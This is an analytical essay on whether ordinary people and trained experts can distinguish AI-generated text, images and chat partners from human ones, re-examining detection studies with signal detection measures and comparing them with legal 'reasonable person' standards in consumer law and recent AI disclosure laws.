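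The review is a rough guide to the public's ability, partly because some of the participants were surgeons, lecturers or other professionals. Ramos also bases the margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many items each judged. By this method, two judges who were right every time wouldn't count as better than chance, so the review can easily miss real ability in small studies.

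Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, came closer to everyday conditions. They had 786 people work by text chat in groups of three, on tasks such as creative writing or an ethical dilemma. Some groups included one or two AI agents, which the researchers didn't disclose. Afterwards, each person labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labelled 31.7 percent of the AI teammates and 27.6 percent of the human ones as AI, which gives a d′ of 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.26).

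Yan and colleagues describe the bias towards answering "human" as slight because β, a measure of bias, was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But β equals e^(c × d′), so it is close to 1 whenever d′ is close to 0, unless the bias is very large. The same response rates give a c of about 0.54, a considerable bias. Part of this bias comes from counting "not sure" answers as failures to say "AI". Excluding them lowers c to about 0.38 and barely changes d′.

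Results for images, audio and video are similar. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people judged all three in surveys that imitated a news feed. They correctly identified 38.8 percent of the synthetic items and 64.6 percent of the authentic ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.33.

The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* gave human and AI-written news fragments similar ratings when judging whether a human or an AI wrote them. This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, since about 98 percent of the fragments came from an AI. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human writing, and the study could easily have missed a d′ (a measure of how well people can tell the two apart) of 0.3. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since its stated minimum of five fragments per participant would make more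 than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318.

In other studies, ordinary people did much better than chance. The 785 participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* had an average d′ of 1.64. A judge with that d′ and a neutral cut-off would be right 79 percent of the time, though the paper calls the result slightly better than random guessing. Participants' sensitivity was highest for social media posts that combined text with a picture, where they often noticed that the two didn't match. Laubrock mentions an experiment in which people separated students' chat messages from AI imitations with an ROC area of 0.82, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3 assuming equal variances.

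| Source | Material | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Images, audio and video | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Yan and colleagues | Teammates in a group chat | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| *Modeling Human Responses* | Social media posts, text only | 0.87 | above 0 |
| Laubrock | German chat messages | 1.3 | not given |
| *Modeling Human Responses* | Social media posts, text and picture | 2.83 | above 0 |

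This range is too wide to sum up as "people can't spot AI." Anyone who wants to know whether the public can recognize a particular product's output has to test that output.

### Which ordinary users?

Whether a machine passes as human can depend on which ordinary users judge it. Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if interrogators don't choose it as the human significantly less than half the time, provided that they do reject Eliza. Online workers chose LLaMA without a persona in 33 of 70 games, or 47 percent, so it passed. Students chose it in 14 of 53 games, or 26 percent, so it failed. Both groups had the same rule and model, and nearly the same instructions. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.10 for the online workers and 0.89 for the students. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. If the researchers had pooled the two groups, LLaMA would have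 failed with 38 percent.

GPT-4.5 without a persona also passed with the online workers and failed with the students. Its pass is partly due to the small sample, since it was judged human in 42 percent of 76 games, which isn't significantly below half.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The students may not have been better judges in general, since the human witnesses also came from a different population in each experiment. A student talking to another student has an easier comparison to make than a 39-year-old online worker talking to a stranger.

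A defender of the ordinary user can accept all of this and still argue that a test should sample the product's real audience. A university that wants to put a chatbot in its students' group chats should test it on those students. This works less well for a general-purpose model, which has many audiences. Its developer could report each group's result separately or average the results, weighted by each group's share of users. If three-quarters of users resembled the online workers and one-quarter the students, the expected rate for LLaMA without a persona would be 42 percent, though that average would describe neither group.

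### The least able users

An average can also hide large differences within a single audience. A bot that fools people 5 percent of the time might fool everyone occasionally, or it might fool the same 5 percent of people every time. The second case is worse if those people keep losing money.

The expected harm is greater still if the people who are easiest to fool also have the most to lose. Suppose 90 users each have a 10 percent chance of falling for a scam and would lose $100, while 10 users each have a 90 percent chance and would lose $1,000. The expected loss is $900 for the first group and $9,000 for the second, or $9,900 in total. Someone who knew only the average chance of falling for the scam, 18 percent, and the average amount at stake, $190, would estimate a total loss of $3,420.

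Evidence on how much people differ in detecting AI outputs is mixed. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, older participants were less accurate, especially with audio, but age explained only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Ramos cites one study in which children aged 6 to 10 identified AI-generated pictures no better than chance and worse than adults, and another in which some adults were consistently better than others at recognizing AI-generated faces. Jones and Bergen found that no personal characteristic, including age and knowledge of language models, predicted accuracy in both of their five-minute experiments.

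Yan and colleagues conclude that people were uniformly poor at recognizing AI teammates, because individual d′ values clustered around zero. Their data can't support this, since each participant judged only two teammates. Someone who can always tell will get both right, but so will about a quarter of people who guess at random. A small group of very good judges, or of people who are unusually easy to fool, would be nearly impossible to detect.

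The obvious remedy is to report percentiles, such as the miss rate of the most easily fooled tenth of users, alongside the average. This takes many judgments from each person. Suppose everyone in a study judges 20 items, with the same 75 percent chance of being right on each. About a tenth of them will get 12 or fewer right by chance, so the study will appear to have found a vulnerable group that doesn't exist.

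Testing each person on more items would help, but *Can Humans Tell?* reports that accuracy fell after about 30 items, as participants tired and increasingly answered "fake". Researchers can spread the items over several sessions, or use a statistical model that separates differences in ability from luck. If they have reason to worry about a particular group, such as children, recruiting enough of that group to test it separately is simpler.

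### People who aren't looking for AI

Most experiments ask people whether an AI produced something, which prompts them to look for AI. Ramos describes a study of 21 women who chatted with a partner that could be a person or a chatbot. When they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, they were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when they didn't. The study is tiny, and the uninformed women may have done worse because they assumed their partners were human, rather than because they couldn't tell the difference. If half the partners were chatbots, that assumption alone would make them right 50 percent of the time.

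Outside experiments, that assumption seems to be common. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied it without asking anyone to identify an AI. They had ChatGPT draft personal messages and then revised them. According to Molnar's University of Michigan article, *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI*, more than 1,300 Americans read messages such as an emailed apology and judged the sender. Some knew an AI had generated the message, some believed a human had written it, some heard it could be either, and some had no information about its source.

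Readers who knew about the AI thought less of the sender. In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, readers who were told nothing credited the sender with as much mental effort as readers who believed that a human had written the message. They apparently assumed that the writer was human. A version of Molnar's article on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer reports that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than people who never used it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) similarly reports that its 1,500 participants didn't suspect AI in professional-quality public health messages unless someone disclosed it.

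People sometimes raise the question of AI authorship themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 percent alleged AI authorship. The share was 35.1 percent (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6 percent in every other category. Some of these reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Nobody knows which of the books an AI wrote, so these figures don't show how often the reviewers were right.

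If the concern is harm in ordinary conditions, a test should use unprompted tasks. Each way of doing this has a drawback. Researchers can let people finish an interaction before asking about it, as Yan and colleagues did, but the question may still raise a doubt the person didn't have. They can compare people's impressions with those of readers who know the source, which avoids the question but reveals little about any one reader. Or they can collect remarks that people volunteer, but this misses everyone who was suspicious and kept quiet.

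### Users who learn

Ordinary users' expectations also change over time. Jones and Bergen argue that their test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's "internal model" of humans and machines. Some interrogators judged Eliza to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Once people learn that a developer can instruct a chatbot to be rude, they will stop treating rudeness as a sign that it is human.

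Results based on ordinary users can change as people learn to recognize a bot. For someone who cares about harm, they should change, because the bot then deceives fewer people. Evaluators can deal with this by dating each result and repeating the test. But a developer who has to satisfy a rule before releasing a product can't know what the public will have learned two years later, so a result that can go out of date is a poor basis for certifying the product.

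Repeated tests also need a way to separate changes in people from changes in machines, for example by keeping the same machine in every round. Eliza happens to have been used in several tests already. Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, with one witness at a time, gives a d′ of about 1.21 for Eliza. The later tests, with two witnesses, give about 1.03 for five-minute conversations and 1.36 for fifteen-minute ones. The samples are small and the conditions differ, so these figures don't show that people have become better or worse at spotting Eliza.

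Eliza is too crude to show whether people are learning to recognize language models. LLaMA with a persona would be a better test. Online workers chose it as the human 65 percent of the time in the five-minute test and 56 percent in the later fifteen-minute one. The drop could come from experience with language models, the extra ten minutes or chance. Anyone can download LLaMA's weights, so researchers could run the same model again in five years with the original five-minute limit.

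## How the law defines the person who must not be misled

Courts and legislators have also had to choose a reference observer. In 1871 the US Supreme Court had to choose between ordinary buyers and experts. The Gorham company had patented a design for the handles of tablespoons and forks, and it accused Le Roy White of copying it. A lower court had decided for White in *Gorham Manuf'g Co. v. White* (1870). The judge thought it was not enough that the likeness might mislead ordinary buyers, and he compared the handles side by side, as somebody in the trade would.

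The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Gorham Company v. White*. It held that a design infringes a patent if an ordinary observer, "giving such attention as a purchaser usually gives", would buy one article believing it to be the other. The justices reasoned that a copy does not deceive experts. An expert can find some difference between almost any two designs, so if experts decided, a copier could escape liability by changing a detail that no customer would notice. In *Graff, Washbourne & Dunn v. Webster* (1912), a later court applied the same reasoning to dishes.

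The rule specifies both who the observer is and how closely they look. A buyer may be much better at telling two spoons apart (have a much higher d′) when comparing them side by side under a lamp than when looking at them in a shop. Since *Egyptian Goddess v. Swisa* (2008), US courts have moved slightly towards an expert observer by assuming that the ordinary observer knows the earlier designs in the field.

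### The reasonable consumer and the average consumer

Consumer law protects the buyer directly, so it must decide how much care to expect of buyers. At first, American judges expected very little. The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes an appeals court that wanted to protect "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices advertising, could act against any statement with a "capacity to deceive", even if it had deceived nobody.

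Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something that matters to the purchase. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. A company that advertises a cure to the terminally ill therefore has to consider how dying people would understand the advertisement. A company that advertises a drug to doctors can assume some medical knowledge.

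The FTC can treat a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people aren't misled. But it disregards odd misreadings by a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The FTC also applies this standard to the source of a message. Its 2016 policy statement covers advertisements that look like news or other independent content. Such an advertisement can be deceptive even if its product claims are true, because readers may trust it more than they would if they knew who was behind it. The policy statement is therefore a fairly close precedent for AI text that passes as human.

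EU law uses an "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies 'average consumer'* (2024) describes this person as notional and typical, and as an objective standard. As in the United States, a practice aimed at a particular group is judged by the average member of that group. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices adds a separate rule for people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a trader could foresee that a practice would distort only such a group's decisions, courts judge it by the group's average member. For example, if a game tricks only small children into buying things, its maker can't defend it by showing that adults aren't fooled.

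In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether the average consumer can be irrational. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. The worry was that this presentation, which the court called framing, would make customers think they had to take both. IPPT's summary of the ruling, *CJEU* (2025), reports that the court held that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that the mere risk of a bias doesn't make a practice unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) call this a cautious update of the standard in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, because someone must still establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behavior in the particular situation. Luzak (2025) notes in *European "consumer" notion* that a practice that would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer"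 remains lawful.

The *Compass Banca* ruling could matter for AI because people often assume that whoever writes to them is human. A court could now treat that assumption as a normal limitation of the average consumer rather than as carelessness, but it would still need evidence that the assumption changed what people did.

### The observers in three AI laws

Three recent laws apply these older standards to AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) cover chatbots that people might mistake for humans. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries".

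| Law | Observer clause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" | The provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to such a person |
| California, SB 243 | "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it human | If so, the operator must give a clear notice |
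| TAKE IT DOWN Act | "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person, is indistinguishable" from an authentic image | If so, the image is a digital forgery |

The two chatbot laws have opposite defaults. If a chatbot leaves a reasonable person unsure whether it is human, its provider must give a notice in the EU, because it isn't obvious that the chatbot is an AI. In California the operator apparently doesn't have to, because someone who is unsure hasn't been misled. The EU provider also has to show that the exception for obvious cases applies, while a Californian who sues over a missing notice would presumably have to show that a reasonable person would have been misled.

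Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that violate it face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article, but they are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text in July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until it had the translations. On its website, updated in November, it describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

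Under the guidelines, a provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and then how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can do without a notice, because developers would have no reason to expect a human, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website needs one. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for the average person.

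Even if the average person would recognize a system as an AI, the guidelines rule out the exception when the general public can use the system and its being an AI is less obvious to children or other vulnerable users. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's users is a child, and 95 percent of the adults but only half of the children recognize it as an AI. About 90 percent of all users recognize it, but the provider must still give a notice.

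The Commission rejects the average person as the reference observer for deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video. A deepfake is content that would falsely appear "to a person" to be authentic or truthful, and under the guidelines, appearing so to one part of the foreseeable audience, such as elderly people, may be enough. The same article therefore uses two different reference observers. A company could have to label a video that fools few viewers overall if it fools many of the older ones.

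An earlier draft of California's SB 243, which LegiPlex reproduces, needed no reference observer because it required a notice at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that, whether or not anybody would be misled. The final law keeps a similar duty only for users the operator knows are minors. For everybody else, it requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled.

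In September 2026, California added further protections for children through Adam's Law. An August version of the bill left the reasonable-person clause unchanged. But as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone, including adults, the protections meant for minors.

Nobody yet knows how courts will read the California clause. *SB 300* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that three business groups told a state committee in July 2026 that SB 243 had not been fully "implemented, interpreted, or enforced". The analysis also quotes research suggesting that users of companion chatbots often know the chatbot isn't a person and become attached to it anyway. If so, many of these products might not mislead a reasonable person, and the law would then require no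 notice to adults, even those harmed by their attachment.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets what looks like the hardest test to meet. Taken literally, "indistinguishable" means a d′ of 0. If viewers who see a fake and a real photograph side by side pick out the fake 60 percent of the time, the fake isn't strictly indistinguishable, but many people who came across it alone would believe it. The words "viewed as a whole" suggest that Congress didn't want a small flaw, such as a badly drawn hand, to save the fake's maker from liability. The reasonable-person standard also rules out the argument that a forensic analyst could tell the difference, much as the Supreme Court ruled out the expert as the observer in *Gorham*.

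### What a survey can prove

Courts often use surveys to decide whether an advertisement or brand name misleads people. In US cases between competitors, a company usually doesn't need a survey if the advertisement it complains about is literally false. If the advertisement is literally true but misleading, the company normally has to show, usually with a survey, that the advertisement misleads a substantial part of its audience.

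A good survey has a control group. Suppose a third of a companion chatbot's users say afterwards that they talked to a human. Some of them may have misread the question or guessed. To account for this, the researchers could show other users the same chatbot with a prominent notice that it is an AI. If 12 percent of those users still say "human", the lack of a notice misled only about 21 percent of the first group. This resembles the correction for false alarms in signal detection theory, except that the comparison is with a clearly labeled AI instead of a real human.

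US courts have accepted evidence that a fairly small share of consumers was misled. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a survey found that about 15 percent of tire buyers thought "safe tire" meant every tire was absolutely safe. The appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15 percent of the public, or even 10 percent. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), another appeals court accepted 15 percent in a dispute over the name of a heartburn medicine. In *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft* (1983), a trademark case about salad dressing, 7.6 percent counted against a finding of confusion. Courts have no fixed cut-off, and judges also consider the survey's wording, its sample and any other evidence.

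These shares are far below the usual pass marks for Turing tests. A machine that convinced 15 percent of interrogators that it was human would fail, but an advertisement that misled 15 percent of its readers could well be illegal. Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose even Eliza as the human in 23 percent of the five-minute games. Some of those choices were probably forced guesses, so the two kinds of percentage aren't directly comparable. But a chatbot that fails a Turing test may still mislead enough people to matter in law.

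European courts rely less on percentages. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg labels, the CJEU told national judges to decide for themselves what an average consumer would expect. They may commission a survey if this is difficult, and national law then determines what share of consumers must be misled. German courts had often treated 10 to 15 percent as enough. The preamble to the 2005 directive states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", so courts must use their own judgment about how a typical consumer would react.

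The reasonable person takes as much care as people ought to take, which may be more or less than the average survey respondent takes. If most people became so careless that they ignored a large notice at the top of the screen, more users would mistake chatbots for humans, but a judge could still decide that a reasonable person would have read the notice. Conversely, a survey might find that most people spot a chatbot because they distrust everything they read online, and a judge might think that nobody should have to be that suspicious.

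A survey figure is evidence about the reasonable person, but it doesn't settle whether that person would be misled. If 21 percent of users were misled, a court still has to decide whether they paid as much attention as one could fairly expect, and whether 21 percent is enough. Researchers can help with the first question by recording what the users saw and how long they spent on it, but they can't answer the second.

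Many cases will have no survey. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid request, which leaves a moderator no time to commission a survey. In a criminal trial, jurors may judge the image by looking at it themselves. They know that the prosecution considers it a fake, so they are likely to look for flaws that someone who came across it online would have missed.

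## The case for the expert examiner

Experts can protect the public from AI output when they read it first, as they often do. An editor sees an article before the public does, and a lecturer marks an essay before it counts towards a degree. If the editor catches every AI-written article, it doesn't matter how many readers those articles would have fooled.

Experts are useful even when nobody plans to employ them as gatekeepers. If ordinary people can't tell AI text from human text, a single judge who reliably can shows that there are differences they miss. An expert's success doesn't show how the public would do, but if capable judges fail, the public will almost certainly fail too, and people will have to check where a text came from by some means other than reading it.

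Experts might also provide a more stable standard. Jones and Bergen's online workers judged LLaMA without a persona to be the human nearly twice as often as their student participants did. On this argument, two panels of experts should agree more closely because they know what to look for and can point to it.

### Five readers and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote the other half from the same headlines and subtitles, at about the same length. The readers decided whether a human or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence and explained their reasons, without being told which answers were right.

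GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who didn't use language models for writing labeled 56.7 percent of the AI articles and 52.5 percent of the human ones as AI, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five readers who often used language models for writing and editing did so for 92.7 and 3.3 percent, for a d′ of about 3.3. The paper also gives the false-alarm rates as 51.7 and 4.0 percent, which changes d′ by less than 0.1. The first group was almost as confident as the second, with average ratings of 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5, so readers' confidence is a poor guide to their expertise.

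The gap comes partly from how the researchers chose their experts. They wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they looked for the best readers. One came from the original group of five. They then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. Five of the ten passed a short trial on difficult articles, and four of those five scored at least 90 percent on the first batch. Six of the ten frequent users therefore didn't qualify, and the first-batch scores overstate the accuracy of the four who did. A reader whose true accuracy is 85 percent would score at least 90 percent on 60 articles about 18 percent of the time by luck.

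The next four batches are a fairer test. Their AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-Pro, and o1-Pro with instructions for avoiding detection. Across these 240 articles, the experts averaged a hit rate of 85.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent, for a d′ of about 2.6. That is still far above the first group's 0.1, though that group read only the first batch. The table shows each expert's results on all 300 articles.

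| Expert | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 3.7 | 0.4 |

Experts 2 and 3 have nearly the same d′, but Expert 3's averages two very different performances. Expert 3 caught 93 percent of the AI articles in the first three batches, then 17 percent of the o1-Pro articles and none of the articles that o1-Pro wrote to avoid detection.

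### Why the panel beat its members

The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong about only one article in 300. The best individual, Expert 5, was wrong about 12.

Voting helps because a majority is wrong only when at least three of the five judges are wrong about the same article. If each judge is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

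10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If five judges are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. Shared mistakes reduce this. If each judge is still right 90 percent of the time overall, but 5 percent of articles fool every judge and mistakes on the rest are independent, the majority is right only 94.9 percent of the time. Adding more judges cannot raise that above 95 percent.

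The experts' error rates in each batch give a rough check on how much their mistakes overlapped. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on about 1.3 of 300 articles on average. If all five had found the same articles hardest and made their mistakes on those, the majority would have been wrong on 14. It was wrong on one, which suggests that the experts made mostly different mistakes.

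The experts' explanations show that they relied on different clues, so an article that got past one could easily fail with another. Expert 1 noticed the names that models often give people, Expert 4 looked at how an article flowed and how specific its details were, and Expert 5 asked whether the quotations sounded natural. These differences also protected the panel when one expert failed. Expert 3 missed all 30 articles that o1-Pro wrote to avoid detection, but at least three of the other four experts caught each one.

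Adding judges to a panel is a poor substitute for choosing skilled ones. The readers in the first group were right about 52 percent of the time. A majority vote of five such readers, judging independently, would be right about 54 percent of the time, and it would take more than 900 of them to reach 90 percent. If judges are usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy further. Five independent judges who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 32 percent of the time.

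Russell and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per reading, so a verdict from five expert readers costs about $14. A university could afford that for a disputed thesis, but a busy forum could not afford it for every post.

### Turing's jury and the Fiendish Expert

In a BBC radio discussion of the imitation game, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing said that the jurors should not be experts on machines and that the machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of them.

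The rule that the jury should contain no experts on machines answers what Jack Copeland calls the "Fiendish Expert" objection to the Turing test. The objection is that somebody who knows enough about computers could always find a question that exposes one, so even a machine that could think would fail. Without such experts, nobody on the jury will know which question to ask.

Turing otherwise made the test hard. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that he let the jury ask "anything" and thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. She takes his main message to be that people shouldn't hold computers to a higher standard for thinking than they hold each other. People decide that their neighbors can think by talking to them, without technical knowledge of brains, so an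 expert on machines would be applying a test that no human has to pass.

The experts in the freelancer study used some cues that have nothing to do with thinking. For example, 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 percent of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah. A judge who knows this can catch many AI articles without judging their quality. That would be unfair to the machine in a test of intelligence, but the name is as good a clue as any other for an editor who wants to know where an article came from.

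Turing's rule is therefore a good reason to keep experts out of a test of thinking, but not out of a test of whether anyone can detect AI output. The objection still has some force in the second kind of test, because an expert's success may depend on a quirk that is easy to remove. Russell and colleagues removed this quirk from the paraphrased batch by telling GPT-4o to use the names from the human articles, and the experts' majority verdict was still right about all 60.

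### What makes a good examiner

The studies Ramos reviewed give little support to the common assumption that the best judge of a text is someone who knows its subject.

| Judges | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Research manuscripts in their field | 54% right |
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts in the style of German theses | 57% of AI and 64% of human texts right |
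| 45 psychologists and psychotherapists | Advice on mental health | No significant ability to tell |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% right |
| 21 security professionals | Phishing-related content | 57% right |
| 2 raters for a physical therapy program | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right |

The lecturers' results give a d′ of about 0.5, so they had some ability, but far less than the freelance experts. Most of the panels were too small to rule out a modest ability. The two physical therapy raters were a striking exception, showing that professionals can do very well on some material. The medical school admissions readers had a similar task but barely beat chance.

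Another explanation is that a judge needs exposure to AI output, not knowledge of the subject. The freelancers provide a small test of this. Three of the four readers in the unsuccessful group worked with text (one as a writer, one in transcription and editing, and one as a tutor, copywriter and author), but they had used language models a few times or never. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used language models daily, but not for writing. The experts, mostly editors, proofreaders and writers, had both kinds of experience. With so few people this is only a hint, but it suggests that neither working with text nor using a chatbot is enough by itself. That would fit the finding that chatbot use predicts little among ordinary judges, most of whom presumably don't routinely correct chatbot text.

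The results differ for images. In *MIRROR*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to distinguish real images from those made by 27 AI systems. Lay users were right 76.9 percent of the time and computer vision researchers 88.3 percent. If neither group favored one answer over the other, these figures correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 2.4. Specialists in detecting AI images did even better, and Liu and colleagues treat their performance as the limit of human perception.

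The vision researchers were not specialists in detecting fakes, and the paper attributes their advantage to long experience with real images. Lay users became more accurate when they could look at real images for reference, which supports this explanation. But computer vision researchers have probably also seen more AI-generated images than most people, and the study can't separate the effects of the two kinds of experience. Its findings still count against the idea that only exposure to AI output matters.

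Knowing a subject can also help an examiner notice that a model has no experience of it. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed might have missed this weakness.

In their own Finnish test, however, the judges' knowledge of their language and culture misled many of them. In 23 rounds, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the model usually wrote the more colloquial reply. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier games with human impostors, language had been the most reliable cue. The judges seem to have known how Finns write but not that a language model could write that way too. They did better when they tested for known limitations and habits of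 language models, though the study has too few such rounds to be sure.

Judges who know the subject know what a person would write, but that helps only if they also know where a model's output is likely to differ. Testing examiners on current AI output is a better way to choose them than relying on their job titles or how often they use a chatbot.

### What training adds

If experience with AI output helps, a course might supply some of it quickly. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 US government analysts took a 30-minute course on the flaws in AI-generated images, such as distorted hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. Before the course, they answered correctly about 70 percent of the time. Members of the public had scored about 75 percent on a larger pool that included the same images, so being an analyst gave no visible advantage.

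The course raised d′ by 0.36, from about 1.1 to 1.5 on the average rates, without significantly changing the criterion. That is a real improvement for half an hour of training, but the analysts still performed well below the experts who read articles.

The paper's claims about accuracy are less reliable. The paper reports that the course raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly through a 14.2-point improvement on real images. Some analysts judged image set A before the course and set B after it, while the others judged the sets in the opposite order. The paper measures the effect of the course by subtracting the first group's change in accuracy from the second group's, but this measures the difference in difficulty between the sets. If the course had no effect and set A was 5 points easier, the first group would get 5 points worse and the second 5 points better, and the subtraction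 would give a training effect of 10 points.

The right comparison is between analysts who had taken the course and analysts who hadn't, on the same images. The paper's estimates imply that the course raised accuracy from 72 to 78 percent on set A and from 68 to 73 percent on set B. The gain was about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, so the course mainly helped analysts catch fakes. Differences between the image sets don't distort the rise in d′, because the researchers averaged the two groups.

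Even on these figures, the analysts did not become worse at recognizing real images. Other courses have had that effect, including one described in the paper that improved accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real faces by 5. The paper also cites a study in which a written checklist without example images made no significant difference. Nobody tested the analysts again days or weeks later, so the benefit may not have lasted.

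### Whether experts give a stabler standard

Good evidence from creative writing supports the claim that experts agree with each other. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, and three language models to imitate well-known authors such as Marilynne Robinson. The writers and 131 lay judges then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

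The judges chose the better-written excerpt, so the test measured preference rather than detection. At first, the models received the same instructions and 20 sample passages as the writers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often the majority preferred the human's excerpt.

| Judges | Models given sample passages | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
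|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay judges | 44.0% | 31.1% |

In the first comparison, the expert writers saw a difference in quality that lay judges either missed or valued differently. The writers also agreed with each other much more than the lay judges did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about writing quality was between 0.41 and 0.67 among the writers and between 0.07 and 0.22 among the lay judges. A developer who repeated the test with a new panel would probably get a result closer to the first one from writers than from the public.

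But the experts' preference also changed much more when the model improved. The share of pairs in which they preferred the human fell by 45 points, compared with 13 for the lay judges. The experts agreed with one another more, but their verdict on one model was a poor guide to the next. Experts can also agree because they share blind spots. Writers who went through similar programs may reward the same qualities, and a model that learns to produce those qualities could win over the whole panel.

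Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results don't show that fine-tuning made AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers, as they suggest. When asked to choose the excerpt closer to the original author's style, the writers picked the fine-tuned model's 81.1 percent of the time. They could hardly have done that if they couldn't tell the excerpts apart. They might have recognized the AI excerpts and still preferred them, or they might have mistaken the better imitation for the human one. Researchers would have to ask the writers which excerpts were AI-written to find out. In later interviews, several writers were shocked to learn what they had chosen, and one had expected to be better at recognizing AI writing.

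### How quickly expertise dates

OpenAI released o1 while the freelancers were still reading, and Expert 3's ability to identify AI text collapsed during the study. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human, and o1-Pro used them often. Expert 3 mentioned formality in two-thirds of the explanations for o1-Pro, but in none for the previous two batches. The Finnish judges made much the same mistake with colloquial language.

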